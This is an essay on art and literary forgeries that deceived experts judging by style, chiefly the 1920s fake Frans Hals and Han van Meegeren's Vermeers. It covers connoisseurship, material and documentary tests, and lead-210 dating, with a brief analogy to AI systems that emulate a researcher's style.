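# Art and literary forgeries that fooled experts judging by style

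## How experts attribute a work by its style

An art forgery is a work made or altered to pass as the work of another person or time. Forgers have produced paintings, manuscripts, printed books and diaries, and experts have accepted many of them because the style was right. Style here means the features of a work that an expert can perceive and compare, such as brushwork, composition, diction or handwriting. The forgeries were usually exposed later by other evidence, such as a pigment, a sheet of paper, an entry in an archive or a confession.

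In the early 1920s a round panel of a laughing cavalier, 36 centimetres across, appeared on the art market. It looked like the work of Frans Hals, the Haarlem portrait painter who died in 1666. Cornelis Hofstede de Groot, whose judgments on Dutch painting hardly anyone could overrule, attributed the panel to Hals, meaning he claimed that Hals had painted it. Chemists then found modern paint on it, and the matter went to court.

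A similar question arises about an emulated researcher, an AI system trained or prompted to produce the work a particular human researcher would produce. Its prose and way of arguing may closely match that person's papers, but its users also want the person's research judgment: the ability to choose good problems, spot false steps and tell which results matter. Forgeries are a useful comparison because they matched the style of someone who didn't make them, and the records often show which check exposed them.

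### What a connoisseur does

Connoisseurship is the practice of judging who made a work by studying it closely and comparing it with the supposed maker's known works. Historians associate it most with the late nineteenth-century Italian critic Giovanni Morelli, although The History of Art History (2012) traces its roots further back.

The connoisseur starts from a reference set of works that scholars accept as genuine, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the precedent class. Assembling one took years. Max Friedländer, the authority on early Netherlandish painting, studied pictures that were rarely signed and often hung in private houses. According to CODART (2015), he spent many months of each year travelling to see them and collected all the photographs he could, though he insisted that a photograph could not replace the original.

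With the reference set in mind, the connoisseur turns to details. Morelli, who had trained in medicine, thought that most people looked at the wrong ones, such as faces and gestures, which painters take trouble over and pupils copy. He preferred details that get little attention, such as ear lobes and fingernails. A painter settles early on a formula for these and repeats it out of habit, so Morelli compared ears with ears and hands with hands, and printed drawings of the forms he considered typical of each master. His best-known success was attributing a sleeping Venus in Dresden to Giorgione. The gallery had catalogued it as a copy after Titian, but most later scholars have agreed that Giorgione at least began it.

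A connoisseur examines a picture's details and whether it fits together as a whole the way the master's pictures do, and reaches a verdict when the two agree. Elsevier's Geïllustreerd Maandschrift (1917), a Dutch monthly, gave the example of a fake Gerrit Dou. The imitator had copied Dou's touch with great skill, but the folds of the drapery lacked the looseness of those in a real Dou. On this view, a forger can learn a master's brushstroke more easily than the overall character of his pictures.

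Much of what experts recognize in a painter's style is hard to put into words. *Het determineeren van oude Hollandsche schilderijen* ("Identifying old Dutch paintings"), a 1916 magazine essay, names some habits that are easy to point to, such as the way Salomon van Ruysdael painted the sky just above the horizon, or Willem van de Velde the Younger's rigging. But it treats Vermeer's touch as unmistakable and impossible to describe, like a small difference in smell, and compares the expert to a taster of coffee or tobacco. This may well be an accurate account of how experts judge, but people without the same ability can't check the result.

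The restorer M. M. van Dantzig tried to improve on this with a checklist of 44 traits of Hals's painting, which he applied to the pictures in a Hals exhibition of 1937. He found nearly all the traits in 33 pictures and rejected the other 83, which had only some of them. Elsevier's Geïllustreerd Maandschrift (1937) ridiculed the procedure as a skittles player's trick for knocking down all nine pins, but conceded that he had correctly rejected the occasional picture. At least one picture in the exhibition was not by Hals. RKD's *Frans Hals and his workshop*, a catalogue from the Netherlands Institute for Art History, records a *Laughing boy* that was shown as a Hals in Haarlem that year. An analysis in 1957 found that its original paint layer contained zinc white, a pigment unavailable to painters before the early nineteenth century. But Van Dantzig also condemned as a late nineteenth-century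 forgery a painting that RKD now catalogues as by Hals and his workshop. Writing the criteria down made them easier to debate, but they still led to errors in both directions.

### Why the eye is often right

Connoisseurs had good reasons to trust their judgment of style. The 1916 essay in Elsevier's Geïllustreerd Maandschrift collected cases in which later evidence confirmed an opinion based on style. Wilhelm Bode concluded from changes in Rembrandt's style alone that Rembrandt had moved from Leiden to Amsterdam a year later than people thought, and the archives confirmed this. The collector Werner Dahl attributed a landscape in Copenhagen labelled Salomon Ruysdael to the obscure Jacob van Mosscher, and removing the frame revealed Van Mosscher's signature. Hofstede de Groot himself recognised a painting in Budapest, attributed to another artist, as the work of Gillis Rombouts, and Rombouts's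 signature was then found on it.

These are real predictions, since nobody would arrive at Jacob van Mosscher by guessing. But the list has two weaknesses. It leaves out the failures, and none of the paintings on it was made to deceive. The van Mosscher in a Copenhagen museum, for example, had been mislabelled by a cataloguer. Experts can recognize a painter by habits he isn't trying to hide, but a forger does try to hide his, often using the same books as the expert.

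For a long time, experts did not worry much about that difference. Anna Tummers, an art historian at Leiden, told Leiden University (2023) that her teacher, the Rembrandt scholar Ernst van de Wetering, regarded forged old masters as no real challenge. He thought the hard problem was telling Rembrandt from his pupils. The 1916 essay acknowledges a similar difficulty with the *Meagre Company*, a militia portrait that Hals began and Pieter Codde finished. In some passages, nobody can tell which of the two applied the paint. Experts can also recognise an artist only within the range that the reference set covers. According to the essay, no one could have identified a large, broadly painted *Tobias* as Koedijck's without a signature, because his known works were all small and fine.

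Experts do not always agree on which works belong in the accepted set. The art historian Claus Grimm rejects Hals's authorship of the *Regentesses*, which the Frans Hals Museum in Haarlem counts among its masterpieces. Rijksmuseum's *Frans Hals scholars split over attributions* reports that the Haarlem museum is a partner in publishing the catalogue that contains his rejection, while the museum's head of collections accepts the picture as fully authentic. A forgery in the set does more harm than this kind of disagreement, because the forger's next fake will then match an "accepted" work.

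### Style, material and documents

Evidence about who made a work comes in three kinds, and each sets the forger a different task.

To match the style, a forger has to study the reference set as closely as the connoisseur does. Wheelock remarks in *The Scientific Examination of Works of Art* that forgers made some of the most careful early-twentieth-century studies of Vermeer's style and technique. Published criteria also help forgers, who can copy the way a master drew ears from Morelli's illustrations. In *De expertise van de expert*, the Belgian scholar R. H. Marijnissen describes a corresponding error by experts. The specialist doubts the object several times, but dismisses the doubt each time by reasoning that no forger could have known a particular detail.

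The second kind of evidence is what the work is made of. A material test examines pigments, binder, canvas, paper or ink, often to find an anachronism, which is any material, word or fact that did not exist at the work's supposed date. Painters kept using most pigments once they had them, so a pigment normally fixes only the earliest possible date, as Droog Magazine explains. One modern pigment in the original paint can therefore disprove an attribution, but finding only old pigments does little to confirm one. Verheyen (2026), for example, found pigments largely consistent with fifteenth-century practice in paintings whose wood came from trees cut around the middle of the seventeenth century.

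A forger needs an old support, a palette without modern colours, and paint that has hardened and cracked like old paint. Wheelock reports that the forger of two "Vermeers" from the mid-1920s, both now in the National Gallery of Art in Washington, painted over partly scraped-down old pictures so that the cracks would look old. The forger also mixed the oil with a protein emulsion that resisted the solvents restorers used to test a painting's age, but used pigments that Vermeer could not have had. The Art Newspaper found from police files that Han van Meegeren, who probably collaborated on those two paintings, later bought natural ultramarine, which then cost more by weight than gold, because he feared that a synthetic blue would expose him.

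Materials can also support an attribution. Scholars often doubted that Vermeer painted *Young Woman Seated at a Virginal* until a thread comparison showed that its canvas came from the same bolt as that of his *Lacemaker*. This evidence is not conclusive, because Vermeer left ten unused canvases when he died and someone else could have painted on one. A shared bolt also does not show what year the picture was painted.

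Documents are the third kind of evidence. Provenance is the record of a work's owners and locations since it was made. A documentary test checks that record, or the contents of the work, against records the forger did not control. The forger has to invent a past for the work and hope that nobody checks it against other sources. Inventing a past can be easier than painting. Marijnissen observes that good forgers of old masters are rare, while people who can fake handwriting are everywhere, and that the most expensive certificates carry the names of experts long dead.

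Even a genuine certificate only records a stylistic judgment, so it adds nothing if the worry is that the style has misled people. It helps to have an independent check, one whose errors have different causes from those of the stylistic judgment. The 1916 essay presents as impressive the fact that three scholars, none knowing the others' opinion, each attributed a picture in Berlin to Cornelis de Man. Such agreement is strong evidence if the picture is not a forgery, but weaker if it might be, because whatever deceives one expert is likely to deceive the other two.

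### The "Frans Hals" of 1924

Hofstede de Groot published the laughing cavalier as a Hals in *The Burlington Magazine* in 1924. The picture was soon the subject of a lawsuit between Frederik Muller & Co. and H. A. de Haas. The court wanted to know whether it was old.

Chemical analyses showed that the picture could not date from the seventeenth century and that its binding medium was a gummy substance soluble in water. RKD also reports modern nails. The British chemist A. P. Laurie gave a fuller account of what seems to be the same examination, in a book extract that a New Zealand newspaper printed in 1935 and Papers Past has digitised. Laurie named neither the picture nor the "famous Dutch expert" who had guaranteed it, and he described the buyer only as an American, so he may have garbled the story or had a sister piece in mind. The details of his account fit closely, though. A Dutch chemist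 found the modern pigments zinc white, cobalt blue and synthetic ultramarine throughout the picture.

Laurie also explained how the forger had prepared for inspection. Restorers of the time dabbed a corner of a painting with alcohol, which dissolves new linseed oil but not old. The forger had brushed a thin coat of size, a weak glue that alcohol does not dissolve, over the paint, so the picture passed as old. The court findings differ slightly, describing a gummy medium rather than glue over oil, but either would resist alcohol but not water. X-rays then showed that modern wire nails, driven in from the front, held the battens on the back, and that the picture's paint covered the nail heads.

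Hofstede de Groot answered with a 92-page pamphlet, *Echt of onecht? Oog of chemie?* (1925) ("Genuine or not? Eye or chemistry?"). In the subtitle, he still described the man's portrait as "by Frans Hals". He said he was as certain of this as he was that Rembrandt painted the *Night Watch*, and he argued that the connoisseur's eye was a better way to judge a painting than laboratory tests.

His position was more defensible than his later reputation suggests. Judging by eye had produced decades of confirmed results, some of them his own. The scientific study of paintings was still new, as Wheelock grants, and A. M. de Wild's Dutch dissertation, which helped give it a framework, did not appear until 1928. Someone in his position could also point out that restorers repaint old pictures, so a modern pigment may be a later addition to a genuine Hals, which is a serious objection to relying on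 any single paint sample.

Restoration does not plausibly explain the findings in this case. If the modern pigments run through the whole picture, the restorer must have repainted all of it, leaving little of Hals's work to recognise. The same restorer would also have had to hammer the nails through the front of the painting and cover every nail head. The comparison with the *Night Watch* was also a poor one, because that painting has a signature, a date and testimony from sitters about what they paid, so its attribution never depended on visual judgement alone.

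Hofstede de Groot later bought the cavalier for his own collection. The RKD catalogue lists four imitations of Hals that he endorsed between 1923 and 1929. One was an *Amused smoker*, which he bought in 1923 and defended even after others had declared it a forgery because its paint dissolved in water. The catalogue attributes both the cavalier and, with some doubt, the smoker to Van Meegeren, while Wheelock names Theo van Wijngaarden as Van Meegeren's partner in the cavalier. Van Meegeren later painted the *Supper at Emmaus*, a fake Vermeer.

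Chemists in that decade helped to identify paintings by Hals as well as to reject them. Michiel Franken, who has studied three early Dutch examinations of Hals's work, describes one in which scientists looked beneath heavy overpainting on a picture in Edinburgh and found a Hals that scholars had believed lost. The cavalier has recently resurfaced, and *Connoisseurship and Technical Analysis* reports that, a century after the trial, researchers are re-examining both the painting and the methods that the court's experts used.

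## Van Meegeren's "Supper at Emmaus"

The paint on the fake Halses and Vermeers of the 1920s resisted alcohol but not water. Han van Meegeren, who probably painted several of them, spent part of the 1930s developing a paint that would resist both. He then used it for "Supper at Emmaus", which admirers compared with the *Night Watch*.

Van Meegeren (1889–1947) came from Deventer and studied architecture in Delft, where he won a gold medal for a drawing of a church interior in the seventeenth-century style. He made his living in The Hague, mostly from portraits. According to the website Essential Vermeer, he sold every picture in a 1922 exhibition of biblical subjects. Critics became less favorable over the decade. From 1928 he responded in *De Kemphaan*, a monthly that attacked modern art, and in 1932 he moved to Roquebrune in the south of France.

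Van Meegeren later told a court that he had wanted to prove his worth to the artists and critics who ignored him. This account is probably too flattering. Jonathan Lopez argues in *The Man Who Made Vermeers* (2008) that Van Meegeren had been forging for money since the 1920s, in a trade that ran through The Hague and London and employed accomplices to invent provenances. An essayist in The New York Review of Books finds Lopez's circumstantial evidence convincing but is undecided about which of the early fakes Van Meegeren painted.

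### The gap in Vermeer's work

Scholars now accept only thirty-odd pictures as Vermeer's, and old documents mention at most ten more. Before the Second World War the number was much less settled. Théophile Thoré, the French critic who revived Vermeer's reputation, listed more than 70 works in 1866, though he doubted some of them himself. Keazor (2014), in *Das System Han van Meegerens*, notes that scholars were still trying to enlarge the list well into the twentieth century, while rising prices made every addition valuable. In 1935 Dirk Hannema, the director of Museum Boymans in Rotterdam (now Boijmans Van Beuningen), exhibited fifteen pictures as Vermeers, at least six of which were by other painters.

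Most of the pictures accepted as Vermeer's were quiet interiors. Two early works were exceptions, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary* (now in Edinburgh) and *Diana and Her Companions* (in The Hague). Both date from about 1654 to 1656. Scholars wondered whether Vermeer had been to Italy before he painted them, and whether the Edinburgh picture was a one-off or belonged to a religious period whose other pictures had yet to be found.

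Another forged Vermeer interior would have invited comparison with the real ones in museums. Van Meegeren painted interiors of a woman reading a letter and a woman playing a lute in 1935 and 1936, but sold neither. He then turned to a gap in Vermeer's known work and painted a religious scene. He borrowed the composition of Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus* in Milan, in which the risen Christ blesses bread at a table and two disciples recognise him. Keazor thinks he also drew on Caravaggio's earlier version in London.

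A Vermeer like this would settle both questions by showing that Vermeer had painted more biblical scenes and that he had studied Caravaggio. Forgers often work this way, according to Keazor, because people look less critically at an object that confirms a theory they have held for years. Lopez goes further in his introduction, excerpted in Harvard Magazine's *A Liar's Biography*, and says that a forger's success depends less on his skill as an artist than on "his use and misuse of history".

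The gap also weakened the stylistic test. Differences from the known interiors count against a new interior, but experts had only one biblical picture for comparison, so they could treat almost any difference from it as new information about Vermeer. They might also have consulted one other religious work, the *Allegory of Faith*, which is theatrical and baroque and looks nothing like Van Meegeren's picture. Abraham Bredius, the scholar who would soon authenticate the *Emmaus*, had discovered and owned the *Allegory*, and Hannema had hung it in his museum until 1928. An essay in The New York Review of Books expresses amazement that both men had forgotten it. But the *Allegory* is a late work, so they could still have believed that Vermeer's early religious manner was plainer.

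### How he made it

Oil paint takes about fifty years to harden thoroughly, so soft paint can reveal a recent forgery. Examiners dabbed the paint with alcohol or tried to push in a heated needle, which went easily into new paint, according to Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren*, a museum account of the case. The account calls this the only forensic test of a painting's age in the first half of the century, which can't be quite right, since chemists had already exposed the laughing cavalier as a forgery by its pigments. But it was the quick test that a forger could expect.

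Van Meegeren needed at least four years to work out a method and then, by Keazor's account, seven months to paint the *Emmaus*. He removed most of the image from a seventeenth-century painting with pumice and water, then painted over what remained and its cracks. The two Washington "Vermeers" were also painted over old pictures and their cracks.

Van Meegeren made his colours mainly from materials that Vermeer could have bought. *The source of infamous forger Van Meegeren's secret supplies exposed* (Bailey, 2010) reports that the London firm Winsor & Newton normally sold one or two ounces of natural ultramarine a year. Between February and May 1931, it filled four orders for a total of nearly twelve ounces, worth about £50. Van Meegeren admitted to buying four ounces, and the police thought he might have bought all of it. He was therefore stocking up about six years before he sold the *Emmaus*.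 He also ground his own paint. According to The American Scholar's *The Faux Arts*, modern tube paint would also have risked exposing him, because it lacks the microscopic traces of hand grinding.

Van Meegeren's main invention was his binder, the substance that holds pigment together. He used phenol-formaldehyde, a synthetic resin sold as Bakelite since 1909, and thinned it with oil of lilac. The smell was so strong that he kept fresh lilacs in the studio to explain it to visitors. Enough heat links the resin's molecules into a rigid network that neither alcohol nor water dissolves. He baked the canvas at 100 to 120 degrees Celsius, which made the paint as hard as if it were centuries old.

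Van Meegeren rolled the hardened canvas over a cylinder to bring out more cracks and washed India ink into them to imitate old dirt. He signed it "IVMeer" in the upper left corner, where the signature is now barely visible, according to Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The Supper at Emmaus*.

### Bredius and the museum

In 1937 a lawyer took the picture to Bredius, who was in his eighties and living in Monaco. The lawyer claimed to be acting for the estate of a Dutch family, and the press later reported that the picture had come out of a linen closet in Paris.

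Bredius was the first scholar to get into the Dutch notarial archives, which had been confidential, and he used them to document painters whom historians had known only as names or initials. Colleagues nicknamed him "the Pope". The Maatschappij der Nederlandse Letterkunde (1947), a Dutch literary society, praised him in its obituary for readily admitting his occasional mistakes. In a 1932 article he rejected a supposed Vermeer landscape as an eighteenth-century picture with scraps of the *View of Delft* added to it, but he accepted a *Man and Woman at a Spinet* that now appears on lists of Van Meegeren's fakes. In a letter to The Spectator (1951), a reader said that in 1932 he had visited the banker who owned that picture and pointed out that its paint wasn't yet dry. He was writing after the scandal, so he may have embellished the story.

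Bredius announced the *Emmaus* in *The Burlington Magazine* in November 1937. He called it perhaps Vermeer's masterpiece, and "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". He admired the signature and the dots of light on the bread, but thought the painting was convincing without them. He dated it to about the time of the Edinburgh *Martha and Mary*, or a little later, as Van Meegeren had intended.

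That sentence shows how little could have counted against the attribution, since Bredius could take any likeness to the other Vermeers as evidence for it and any difference as a new side of the painter. He was also delighted that the picture was untouched and unrestored. Old pictures seldom survive in that state, and its condition might have made him ask where it had been for almost three centuries, which few people alive were better able to investigate. The museum's register still gives only one name under provenance, the dealer D. A. Hoogendijk.

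The *Emmaus* passed the tests of the day, including one that showed alcohol did not soften its paint. Some accounts add that tests of its white lead, X-rays and a spectroscopic examination of its colours were also satisfactory. Van Meegeren had planned for most of these tests. Keazor observes that nobody looked for Bakelite because nobody suspected its use, even in a forgery.

In October 1937 Edward Fowles and Armand Lowengard, who worked in Paris for the art dealer Joseph Duveen, inspected the picture at a bank and cabled New York that it was a "rotten fake". They had judged correctly by eye, but their cable was a private business message, and readers of the *Burlington* saw only Bredius's opinion. Duveen's firm had itself been fooled in 1927, when it bought a fake Vermeer *Lacemaker*, with a certificate from Wilhelm Bode, and sold it to Andrew Mellon. An outsider who knew both opinions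 of the *Emmaus* would therefore have had to choose between Bredius and Duveen's firm, each of which had accepted at least one fake Vermeer.

The Rijksmuseum offered Vermeer's *Love Letter* in exchange for the *Emmaus*, according to CODART's *De valse Vermeers van Van Meegeren*, which reproduces the Boijmans museum's text for a 2010 exhibition. Hannema refused and kept the picture for Rotterdam. The exhibition text gives the price as 540,000 guilders, but the museum's announcement of its own research a year later, in CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*, gives 520,000, as do Keazor and Museum de Fundatie's *Founder Dirk Hannema*. The lower figure is better supported. The money came from the Rembrandt society, the shipowner Willem van der Vorm, some private collectors in Rotterdam, and Bredius himself.

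In the summer of 1938 the museum showed the *Emmaus* among 450 masterpieces from Dutch collections, and it was the greatest attraction. Within a year of the painting's discovery, Time's *Art* (1938) used the forgery as evidence about Vermeer's life, reporting that its composition resembled a Caravaggio he could only have seen in Rome as a young man.

Visitors today find it hard to understand how anyone was taken in. The faces are gaunt and the eyelids heavy, and the picture closely resembles the religious paintings that Van Meegeren had signed with his own name in the 1920s. Much of this reaction comes from hindsight. Morris (2009), in *More Bamboozling*, points out that the painting's awfulness became obvious only after Van Meegeren confessed, and Schjeldahl (2009), in *Dutch Master*, remarks that what people believe about a work affects how they experience it. Lopez told Morris that German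 exhibitions of the 1930s were full of similar scenes, with humble people gathered round a table for a simple meal. This current style may have made the *Emmaus* look moving and natural to people who would have spotted an imitation in the taste of an earlier decade. If Lopez is right, experts who had grown used to the same pictures were likely to make the same mistake.

### How one fake made room for the next

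Five more biblical "Vermeers" followed. The prices below are those that Essential Vermeer lists, except for the first, which is the figure settled above.

| Picture | Painted | Buyer | Price in guilders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Supper at Emmaus* | 1936–37 | Museum Boymans | 520,000 |
| *Head of Christ* | 1940–41 | D. G. van Beuningen | 400,000–475,000 |
| *The Last Supper* | 1940–42 | D. G. van Beuningen | 1,600,000 |
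| *The Blessing of Jacob* | 1941–42 | Willem van der Vorm | 1,270,000 |
| *Christ with the Adulteress* | 1941–42 | Hermann Göring | 1,650,000 |
| *The Washing of the Feet* | 1941–43 | The Dutch state | 1,250,000–1,300,000 |

Van Meegeren's forgeries sold for higher prices over time, even as their quality declined. Keazor describes the later pictures as more quickly and carelessly painted, and closer to Van Meegeren's own modern style than to Vermeer's. Van Meegeren even reused props, such as the white jug from the *Emmaus*.

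Nelson Goodman explained how this could happen in *Languages of Art* (1968), a book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) counts as a turning point in the analytic philosophy of art. He argued that a forgery can differ aesthetically from an original even if a viewer can't yet see the difference. Knowing that two pictures have different origins gives the viewer a reason to look harder, and with practice people may learn to see what they missed. Van Meegeren seemed to be a problem for this view, because the experts of 1937 had plenty of practice and still missed what a casual visitor now notices at once.

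Goodman replied that visitors now can compare two pictures and look for a difference, whereas the experts had to decide whether a new picture belonged in the precedent class, the set of pictures already accepted as Vermeers. Each Van Meegeren that entered this class changed the standard for the next. Heavy eyelids were not typical of Vermeer and should have counted against the *Emmaus*, but once it had been accepted, they counted in favour of the *Last Supper*.

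The effect was large because there were so few pictures. Experts knew of one biblical Vermeer before 1937, and by the end of 1943 they accepted seven, six of them by Van Meegeren. Keazor describes the same mechanism without mentioning Goodman. Experts compared each new find with the *Emmaus* and its siblings instead of with real Vermeers, and the pictures were bound to match because Van Meegeren had painted them all. In one sense, then, the experts judged the style correctly, since they recognized that the pictures were by the same painter, but they mistook him for Vermeer.

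Van Meegeren sold Van Beuningen the *Head of Christ* and then pretended to find the *Last Supper* for which it was supposedly a study, so the first fake gave reason to expect the second. He copied the head of the *Girl with a Pearl Earring* for the Saint John in a *Last Supper*, which also tied the new works to a real Vermeer.

The war made checking harder. Dutch museums had put their pictures into storage, and the *Emmaus* was moved to limestone caves near Maastricht, so experts had to rely on memory and photographs. They also rushed because they feared that a national treasure would leave for Germany.

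Goodman thought that further mistakes had become inevitable, which slightly overstates the case. Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in his diary that it was absurd to believe for one moment that Vermeer had painted anything as bad as *The Washing of the Feet*. The diary, which CODART quotes, came to light only recently. Even someone with no eye for painting could have asked where all the new Vermeers were coming from. Studio International (1967) pointed out that several religious Vermeers had turned up in quick succession when only one had been known before. Vermeer has perhaps forty pictures to his name, and only one biblical work had turned up in over 250 years before six appeared in about six years.

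Experts accepted the *Emmaus* because it filled the gap. Goodman's argument does not explain this, since no earlier picture of its kind had prepared the way, but it does explain why experts found the later pictures hard to reject and why everyone finds them easy to reject now. Once Van Meegeren's confession had removed the fakes from Vermeer's precedent class, they formed a class of their own. In 1947 Van Dantzig, the restorer who listed 44 traits of Hals, published photomontages that set details of the *Emmaus* beside others from Vermeer and from Van Meegeren's signed work. He maintained that he had recognised the forgery in 1939 and that the war had delayed his book. Keazor finds the comparisons illuminating, but notes that they became possible, and convincing to others, largely because Van Meegeren had confessed.

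### The confession and the laboratory

In May 1945 an Allied officer, Captain Harry Anderson, found *Christ with the Adulteress* in Göring's art collection. Göring had got it from the German banker and dealer Alois Miedl in exchange for 137 paintings by one count and 200 by another. Investigators traced the painting through Miedl to Van Meegeren, and on 29 May the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling a national treasure to the enemy. On 12 June he told them he had made the painting himself. He also confessed to the *Emmaus*, the other biblical Vermeers and two paintings in the style of Pieter de Hooch.

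The experts did not believe him. In a July 1945 newspaper report quoted by Morris, the director of the Rotterdam museum called him a fantasist with a grudge against museums. A restorer in The Hague who had recently moved the *Emmaus* to a new canvas said that if it was fake, its painter must be a genius at forgery. *Time* noted that some of the doubters stood to lose considerable prestige.

The doubts about Van Meegeren's confession were reasonable, because he had a strong motive to lie. Collaboration could carry the death penalty, and selling Göring a fake was much easier to defend than selling him a real Vermeer. So the authorities gave him paint and canvas, and between July and December 1945 he painted another "Vermeer", *Jesus among the Doctors*, in front of witnesses. He finished it almost two years before the trial, although popular accounts often place the scene in the courtroom. The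 painting showed that he could work in the style of the disputed pictures, but not that he had painted them.

The court turned to an international committee led by Paul Coremans, a Belgian chemist. He did the technical work with Wiebo Froentjes of the Dutch ministry of justice and Martin de Wild, who wrote the 1928 dissertation. Van Meegeren demonstrated his methods to the experts, so they knew what to look for. They found phenol-formaldehyde resin in the paint. This strongly supported the confession, since a man who was only boasting could not have known that there was a twentieth-century plastic in pictures that experts took to be almost three centuries old.

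RKD's *Counting Vermeer* describes evidence from X-radiographs that did not depend on his account. In a genuine old master, the surface cracks correspond to those in the X-ray image, presumably because they run down through the layers of paint. The disputed pictures had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-rays, as one would expect if somebody had cracked a new top layer.

The X-rays also showed how the painter had built up the faces. Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* has a strong contrast between light and dark areas in the X-ray, while the head of Saint John in Van Meegeren's *Last Supper*, which he took from that picture, has hardly any. Van Meegeren had copied the visible surface but built up the paint underneath differently. Coremans sent X-radiographs to George Stout and Rutherford Gettens at the Fogg Museum at Harvard for comment.

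The hardness of the paint was now also evidence that the painting was a forgery. Strong acids and alkalis attack old oil paint but did not damage this surface. Van Meegeren's paint was tougher than genuine old paint, a difference the alcohol test could not detect.

He had also become careless about pigments. Bailey reports that Christ's robe in the *Emmaus* contains natural ultramarine, but that the committee found cobalt blue in the *Adulteress*, the picture sold to Göring. Van Meegeren could no longer get ultramarine from London during the war. Cobalt blue dates from the early nineteenth century and had helped expose the false Hals twenty years before. With one good sample, a chemist could have identified the *Adulteress* as a forgery in 1942 without any information from Van Meegeren.

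The trial opened in Amsterdam on 29 October 1947, with the forgeries hanging in the courtroom. The prosecutor had dropped the collaboration charge and charged van Meegeren with forgery and fraud. He pleaded guilty, and on 12 November the court sentenced him to a year in prison, half what the prosecution had asked for. He died of a heart attack on 30 December, before serving any of the sentence.

### Decoen's objections

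Jean Decoen, a restorer and art expert in Brussels, accepted that Van Meegeren was a forger, but argued in a 1951 book that the *Emmaus* and Van Beuningen's *Last Supper* were genuine Vermeers. He thought Van Meegeren had come across these two paintings, used them as models for his fakes, and then claimed all of them as his own. Decoen wanted a new examination.

This was less absurd than it sounds, because it would explain why the *Emmaus* was so much better than most of its successors, and a vain man might well have claimed a masterpiece he had merely found. Later defenders added that Van Meegeren was too mediocre a painter to have made the two pictures. They also complained that writers on the case confused the deep cracks that start in the ground layer with the much finer ones that form at the surface. To account for his silence about where he got the pictures, they said that dealers often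 can't explain where theirs come from.

Van Beuningen sided with Decoen. He demanded that Coremans publicly admit his error, and when Coremans refused, Van Beuningen sued him for £500,000 for damaging the value of his Vermeer. Van Beuningen died in 1955, before the case was decided. At a hearing in 1958, Coremans produced a photograph of an old hunting scene thought to be by Abraham Hondius. The X-ray of the *Last Supper* showed the same scene under the paint. A witness confirmed that Van Meegeren had bought the hunting scene in 1940. If so, somebody had painted the *Last Supper* over it in or after that year, whatever its cracks or quality suggested. The court found for Coremans.

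The hunting scene proved nothing about the *Emmaus*. The case against Decoen on that picture rests on chemical tests, which later laboratories repeated with better instruments. In the 1960s American scientists measured the radioactivity of its white lead and found that the lead was modern. In 1977 the Dutch state forensic laboratory used gas chromatography, which separates a sample into its chemical components, and confirmed the committee's conclusions for both of Decoen's pictures. The argument from quality also relied on style, which had misled people in the first place.

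Hannema maintained until his death in 1984 that the *Emmaus* was genuine, and Museum de Fundatie, which he founded, reports that he showed little interest in the evidence. He also came to believe that Vermeer had painted far more than his known works, and he identified seven Vermeers in his own collection. They are genuine seventeenth- and eighteenth-century paintings, but by other artists, and one shows a fish on an earthenware dish. Perhaps using the *Emmaus* as a standard for judging other paintings had left him with no clear idea of what Vermeer could not have painted. The Vermeer scholar A. B. de Vries, by contrast, removed every doubtful work from his catalogue after the scandal, reducing it from 43 works in the 1939 edition to 35 in the 1948 edition.

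### Later findings

According to CODART, the paint of Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* includes pigments that did not exist before the nineteenth century. Research that the Boijmans museum published in 2011 corrected the decades-old belief that he had used only seventeenth-century pigments and that only the resin and the cracks were wrong. *Re-examination of Vermeer forgeries* (Wallert, 2011) covers several yellows and blues, including synthetic ultramarine and cobalt blue.

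The modern pigments in the paint make the examiners' failure in 1937 look worse. They could have argued that nobody would think to test for plastic resin, but they knew modern pigments well. However, a sample shows only what is in the spot it comes from, and one from Christ's robe would have contained natural ultramarine. Finding the modern pigments would have taken several samples from a picture that its admirers were praising for being untouched.

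In 1960 Geoffrey Webb, an officer who had investigated Nazi looting, gave the Courtauld Gallery in London a version of *The Procuress*, a brothel scene by Dirck van Baburen. Webb believed that Van Meegeren had painted it. Vermeer's mother-in-law had owned a version of the scene, and Vermeer put it in the background of two of his own pictures. In 2009 scientists found no modern pigments in the Courtauld's canvas, and newspapers reported that it might be a real seventeenth-century picture that Vermeer had known.

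Two years later, for a BBC programme, the Rijksmuseum tested a particle of the paint for phenol-formaldehyde. *Fakes after Han van Meegeren* reports that the test was clearly positive. The earlier analysis was correct, but it had looked only for the wrong pigments. Winterthur now attributes the picture to Van Meegeren because no other forger is known to have used Bakelite, a phenol-formaldehyde resin. The resin is good evidence that the paint is modern, but the attribution is less certain because another forger could have read the recipe in reports of the trial.

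## Dating van Meegeren's paintings by the radioactivity of their lead

The experts at Van Meegeren's trial knew to look for Bakelite because he had told them how he worked. In the 1960s chemists in Pittsburgh developed a test that did not depend on knowing the forger's method. It measures the age of lead white, a pigment made from lead metal. Artists have used lead white for over 2000 years. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) published the test in *Science*. The National Gallery of Art in Washington, which owned two doubtful Vermeers, supported the research.

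### How the test works

Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a chain of other radioactive elements and ends as stable lead. The test uses two members of the chain, radium-226, which has a half-life of about 1600 years, and lead-210, a radioactive form of lead several steps further down, which has a half-life of 22 years. In undisturbed rock the chain replaces lead-210 as fast as it decays, so lead-210 and radium-226 have the same activity, or number of disintegrations per minute. Keisch (1970), in *The Mysterious Box*, a booklet for young readers, compares the chain to lakes joined by waterfalls, where the small lower lakes stay full as long as the top one is full.

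During smelting, most of the radium goes into the slag, while the lead-210 stays with the rest of the lead. With little radium left to replenish it, the lead-210 decays until its activity has fallen to that of the remaining radium. White lead a few decades old therefore has more activity from lead-210 than from radium, and in white lead from Vermeer's time the two should be equal.

Let P(t) be the activity of lead-210 in a sample t years after smelting, and R the activity of its radium, both in disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. The excess of one over the other shrinks exponentially:

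P(t) − R = (P(0) − R)e^(−λt)

Here λ is the decay constant of lead-210, ln 2 divided by 22 years, or about 0.0315 per year. The equation treats R as constant, which is a reasonable approximation because radium loses only about 7 percent of its activity in 150 years.

The idea was older than the 1967 paper. In 1928 someone tried it on one old and one recent sample, and around 1940 a larger study measured the total alpha radiation from old and new lead. But the instruments of the time could not distinguish the radium from the elements below it in the decay chain, so the results were useless for dating.

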